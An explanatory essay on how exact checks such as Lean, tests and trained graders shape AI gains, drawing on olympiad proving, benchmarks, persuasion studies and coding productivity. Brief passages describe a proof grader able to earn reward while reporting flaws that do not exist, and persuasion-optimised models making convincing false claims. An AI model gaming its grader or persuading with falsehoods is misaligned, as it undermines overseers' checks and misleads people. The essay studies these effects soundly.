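Unlike reasoning models, Gemini 1.5 Pro was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 reasoning models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Having the reasoning models review their answers in a separate step added almost nothing. Any remaining wrong answer has already passed one check by the same model, so it will probably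 pass another. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that reasoning models gained little from extra self-correction, which took much more time.

The checks a model makes during an attempt do seem to work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model corrected some errors, but only DeepSeek-R1 did so without a substantial loss of accuracy. So reasoning models can find and fix their own mistakes while they work, which partly overturns the 2023 result. This raises the success rate of each attempt but does little to help a system choose among finished ones. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models, and the strongest current ones may judge their own work better.

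### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language, a year after AlphaProof had needed Lean to reach silver. This is the best evidence that a system can solve hard problems without an executable check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported a similar result in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and explained how its system checks proofs. Its researchers had found that an ordinary model asked to write and assess a proof tends to call it correct even when a separate grader easily finds flaws, so they trained a grader.

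The training data for one proof grader came from 17,503 contest problems, for which a model wrote proofs. Human experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its prediction and the expert's score.

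Under this reward, a grader can get full marks for giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if the flaws it reports don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the first grader's reports. The average quality of those reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself did the scoring.

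The model that writes proofs learned from the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on how honest and accurate that assessment was, so it earned more reward by admitting a flaw than by hiding it. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so the system graded each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier confirm any reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced the human experts.

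To solve a hard problem, the finished system works as follows:

1. Write 64 proofs and grade each one 64 times.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, and pair each with eight of its reports, preferring those that found flaws.
3. Write a revised proof from each pair and add it to the pool.
4. Repeat up to 16 times, or stop when a proof passes all 64 gradings.

This is the same search that earlier filter-and-repair systems perform, but with reports in ordinary language instead of error messages. Repeated grading catches flaws that a single reading would usually miss. If a grader has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw in one reading, it will miss the flaw in all of 64 independent readings about 4% of the time. But if the grader is bad at spotting the flaw and finds it only once in a thousand readings, it will still miss it in all 64 readings 94% of the time.

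Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition, where the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and part of another. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 of the system's gradings, and on the other problems it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs, so it was not simply approving everything.

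The experts' marks are much stronger evidence than the paper's other results, many of which rely on the trained grader's verdicts. They also cover IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems developed at Google DeepMind, on which the system beat Deep Think in the basic half and was competitive with it in the advanced half. However, DeepSeek tested the system after the three contests, so some solutions may have been in its training data. Checking also takes many gradings, with 4,096 for the first batch of proofs alone.

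Contest problems also suit this approach because each has a known solution of a few pages, and thousands of similar problems with agreed standards of proof are available for training. A research proof may run to hundreds of pages and depend on a claim that few people can assess. OpenAI's agents apparently found their Navier–Stokes proof mostly in ordinary language, so search without a formal check can work in research too, but the company had the result formalised in Lean before announcing it.

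## Why tools bring steep gains in some domains and not in others

The olympiad proofs in ordinary language are hard to reconcile with a popular explanation of where language models improve fastest. According to this explanation, tools (programs a model can call, such as a compiler or a search engine) bring steep gains only in domains where running a program can check the answer. In programming and formal mathematics, a system can catch an error and try again before building on it, but in most other work the error remains and can spoil everything that follows.

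Exact checks bring little gain in some domains, and steep gains sometimes appear without them. Both could count against this claim, but simple arithmetic shows why a good check can have such a large effect.

### Errors over twenty steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. Without a check, the chance that all 20 steps are right is $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%.

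With an exact check after every step and up to three tries per step, a step fails only if all three are wrong, which happens $0.2^3$ = 0.8% of the time. The chance of completing the task rises to $0.992^{20}$, or 85%.

A leaky check helps much less. Suppose it accepts every right step but also half of the wrong ones, and the system can retry without limit. Out of 100 tries at a step, the check accepts the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Eight in nine accepted steps are right, so a 20-step task succeeds $(8/9)^{20}$ of the time, or about 9%. Unlimited retries don't fix this, because the system moves on as soon as the check accepts a step, even a wrong one.

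With unlimited tries, the result depends on how many errors the check lets through:

| Share of errors that pass | Share of accepted steps that are right | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 9% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 38% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 61% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 78% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 95% |

Catching the first half of the errors adds only eight points, while catching most of the rest adds far more. If $n$ is the number of steps, $p$ the chance of getting one right and $f$ the share of errors that pass, the chance of success for small $f$ is about

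$$e^{-nf(1-p)/p}.$$

Halving $f$ therefore helps as much as halving the number of steps.

Small changes in the model have a similar effect:

| Chance of getting a step right | 20 steps, no check | 20 steps, exact check, three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 7% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 27% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 85% |
| 90% | 12% | 98% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 60% to 80%, the system with the check goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, while the system without it still almost always fails. A jump like this might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 could write a compiler that handled the Linux kernel when a model from a few months earlier could not, although Carlini doesn't report success rates for individual steps.

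The timing of the check also matters. On average, the system needs about 87 complete runs, or some 1,700 steps, if an exact check works only on the finished result, but just 25 steps if the check works on every step. Lean gives a prover something close to this advantage by checking each tactic.

In real tasks, an agent may notice an early error later and undo it, so unchecked work can be more reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Retries can also help less than it suggests, because some steps may be beyond the model. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being impossible for the model, and the model gets the others right 84% of the time. Its average is still about 80%, but even an exact check with unlimited tries can't raise its chance of completing all 20 steps above $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics fits this pattern, since Lean checked every tactic there just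 as strictly as in other areas.

Some of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. If a grader gave credit for each right step, the three-try check would raise the score from 80% to 99%. The score instead rises from 1.2% to 85% because the grader gives no credit unless every step is right. Graders usually score programs and proofs this way, but seldom essays.

### The verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made a related claim about how AI systems learn. Wei, an AI researcher, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

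1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions by quality, beyond passing or failing them.

The problem of fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all five conditions. A new diet fails the second because it is easy to propose but would take years to test. People can sometimes make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of tests.

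Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The prediction is hard to refute as worded, because anyone can say that the tasks AI has failed to solve are impossible.

The law concerns training, and a check that helps to train a model may be missing when the model faces a new problem. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* draws this distinction. A programming task that comes with its own tests is verifiable while someone is solving it. With contest mathematics, there may be a collection of old problems with known answers, but no key to the new one. Some examples:

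| Task | Check during training | Check while solving a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal statement | Lean | Lean |
| Contest problem with a numerical answer | Answer key | None |
| Fixing a newly reported bug | Tests that developers wrote with their fix | Existing tests and any the agent writes |
| Changing someone's opinion | Surveys after earlier conversations | None that a program can run |

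Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, uses its check while solving a problem. He remarks that AlphaEvolve in a sense overfits to that one problem, which does no harm when it is the only problem anyone wants solved.

Executable checks can help a model both during training and while it works on a task, and the two effects are hard to separate in practice. A model may be good at programming mainly because it trained on tasks with such checks, and much less because it can run tests as it works.

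### Training with a verifier or a reward model

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the type of reward matters. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a reward. They used the same training method for every copy and gave each one 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a key or from a reward model that scored the whole reply without seeing a key.

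The table gives some of the results. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns show how often a judging model preferred the tested model's replies over a reference model's in open-ended conversation.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
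| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

A copy of the model trained only on chat received no feedback on whether its answers were correct, yet it did almost as well at mathematics and programming as a copy trained with a verifier. Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have picked up some information about correctness from the human preferences it was trained on. On the harder AIME problems, the copy trained with the verifier scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%. The copy trained on chat was far better at conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

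The reward model brought a very large gain in conversation, where there is no executable check. This weakens the idea that mathematics and programming improved only because they have verifiers, and it also counts against a strict reading of Wei's law.

The result may not extend to the strongest models. The study used small models that wrote single, fairly short replies and did not work as agents. A thousand chat prompts produced more than half the gain on MATH500, so the training may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Leading developers train for much longer on much harder problems, where the verifier's small advantage on AIME could grow.

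### Gains that are hard to measure

The same study shows how uncertain scores become without an answer key. When Yin, Fu and colleagues replaced the judging model, Qwen2-72B, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained copy's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. Both judges ranked the copies in the same order, but the chat-trained copy's lead over the copy trained with a verifier shrank from 31 points to 13.

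Progress in checkable domains may therefore look faster partly because researchers can measure it better. Wei cites AI's success in solving most benchmarks as evidence for his law, but he acknowledges that a benchmark that fails his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If researchers mainly adopt benchmarks that are easy to check, most of the benchmarks AI solves will be easy to check, regardless of its progress on other tasks.

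The same loop of generating, checking and repairing can run in domains that have no such benchmarks. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to philosophy, poetry and the annotation of AI behaviour. Given a question such as "Should we fear death?", the system lays out the decisions that lead to different answers, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. It then checks that the options at each decision are distinct and that none is missing, and repairs any decision that fails. Fifteen people who tried the system said it helped them understand the range of answers, but this gives no success rate to compare with a programming benchmark. Ye and colleagues also note that researchers had evaluated earlier methods of this kind, such as voting and tree search over reasoning steps, on tasks with a verifiable objective.

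### The same model with and without feedback

Comparisons that hold the model fixed avoid part of the training problem. In puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, an exact verifier greatly raised GPT-4's success in Blocksworld, but added only a few percentage points when the same puzzles were reworded with misleading terms. The rules and the verifier were the same, so the gain was smaller because GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan for the reworded puzzles.

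Gains on real software have been smaller. For example, a second run of the agent's script improved the score of Mohsin and colleagues' system by five points. SWE-agent's larger early gain came from several tools at once.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools separately on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple computer games with unstated rules. The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, by contrast, come with solved examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, acts, sees how the grid changes, and has to work out the goal.

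Fox and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a log of every action and the grid that followed, and varied the tools for using it:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, and editing files | 41.2% |

With all the tools but no log, the score was 24.0%. So the log with only a file reader and the tools without the log each helped much less than the log and tools together, probably because the agent can test its programs against the log. In one game that came without an executable check, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made its own. It wrote a simulator based on its guess at the rules, replayed the recorded actions in it, and compared the predicted grids with the real ones. When they differed, it revised a rule.

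The 11 points from adding Python may not all have come from checking, because agents also used Python to search the log and plan routes. In a maze with two blocks to steer, the agent's program searched possible positions and found routes of more than 50 moves. The agent scored 100% in all five runs of this game, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In games where the current grid shows most of what matters, the log made little difference.

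The scoring also favours this method. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that only actions sent to the game count, not reasoning, tool calls or retries. An agent can therefore try a thousand moves in its own simulator without lowering its score.

Even these comparisons don't completely remove the effect of training. A model that learned to program from failed tests is probably unusually good at using them, and it might gain less from a check that is equally exact but unfamiliar.

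### A steep gain from memory alone

The largest recent gain from changing a harness came without adding a new check. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue from it.

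| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same maximum effort, the gain was 36 points. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

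The benchmark's scoring magnifies the effect of forgetting. If a typical human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human because it has to rediscover a rule gets only a quarter of the credit.

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor counterexample to the claim that tools bring steep gains in domains where results can be checked. Its games are deterministic and have definite goals, so an agent can test any guess about the rules by making a move. But the model could do that in both harnesses, and the gain came from remembering what earlier moves had revealed. A steep gain in a checkable domain therefore doesn't prove that better checking caused it.

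Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a harness's effect look like the model's. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement.

### Persuasion without an executable check

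No program can determine in advance whether a message will change someone's mind, yet AI systems are very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral conversation. AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

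This disproves the broad claim that AI does well only where a program can check its work. It is weaker evidence about tools, because the study compared AI with people, not one model with and without a tool. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI's effect on opinions was also mostly temporary, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

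An earlier experiment did hold the model fixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

Using a reward model to choose among replies raised the average persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from.

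A fallible check can bring a worthwhile gain, at least for a weak model. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model predicted only changes of opinion, so it could score a false claim highly if people found it convincing.

### More code but few more releases

Software has compilers and tests, so if the claim is right, gains there should be steep. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated combined effect.

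| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The study also looked at four app marketplaces. Most had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

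Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and human effort. At such a low value, more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of production with AI output $A$ and human effort $H$, counted equally, this elasticity gives

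$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling $A$ raises $Y$ by 21%. Multiplying $A$ by ten raises $Y$ by 26%, and larger increases in $A$ cannot push the total gain above that. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the limit shows why writing much more code may produce few extra releases.

These estimates come from observing developers who chose to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues matched them with similarly active developers from a year earlier, but some may have adopted a tool just as they were starting a busy project. The study covers no internal business software and measures quality only indirectly. It also doesn't isolate the effect of running code, and even autocomplete, which doesn't run code, raised commits by about 40%.

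Tests can still explain part of the pattern, because they can show that a change works as specified but not that anyone wants the product. The low use of new apps may mean that many of them are poor or that people need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

### The form of the claim that survives

Better memory, a reward model and greater speed have all brought large gains without a new executable check, so such checks are not the only source of large gains. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that an exact check can turn a system that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds, as long as the check covers nearly every step that can go wrong and the model gets each step right reasonably often.

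In the 20-step example, the gain from tools depends heavily on how many steps they can check. Suppose 15 steps have an exact check with unlimited tries, and the other five have no check. The 15 will all be right in the end, but at 80% each, the five unchecked steps all succeed only $0.8^5$ of the time, or 33%, and improving the checked steps further can't raise the success rate of the whole task above that. In Google DeepMind's search for quantum circuits, Lean could check nearly everything the researchers wanted from a circuit. For a new app, tests may check the code but not the decision about what to build.

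It remains unclear how much of the difference between domains comes from the lack of a reliable check. An experiment could use human experts as the verifier for work that no program can check, such as legal advice or essays. The same model would attempt each task equally many times with and without their verdicts, and other experts would grade the results blind. If reliable verdicts produced steep gains on these tasks too, the lack of a check would be the main obstacle. If they didn't, the more likely problem would be the model's proposals, as seems to have been the case in Blocksworld with misleading words.
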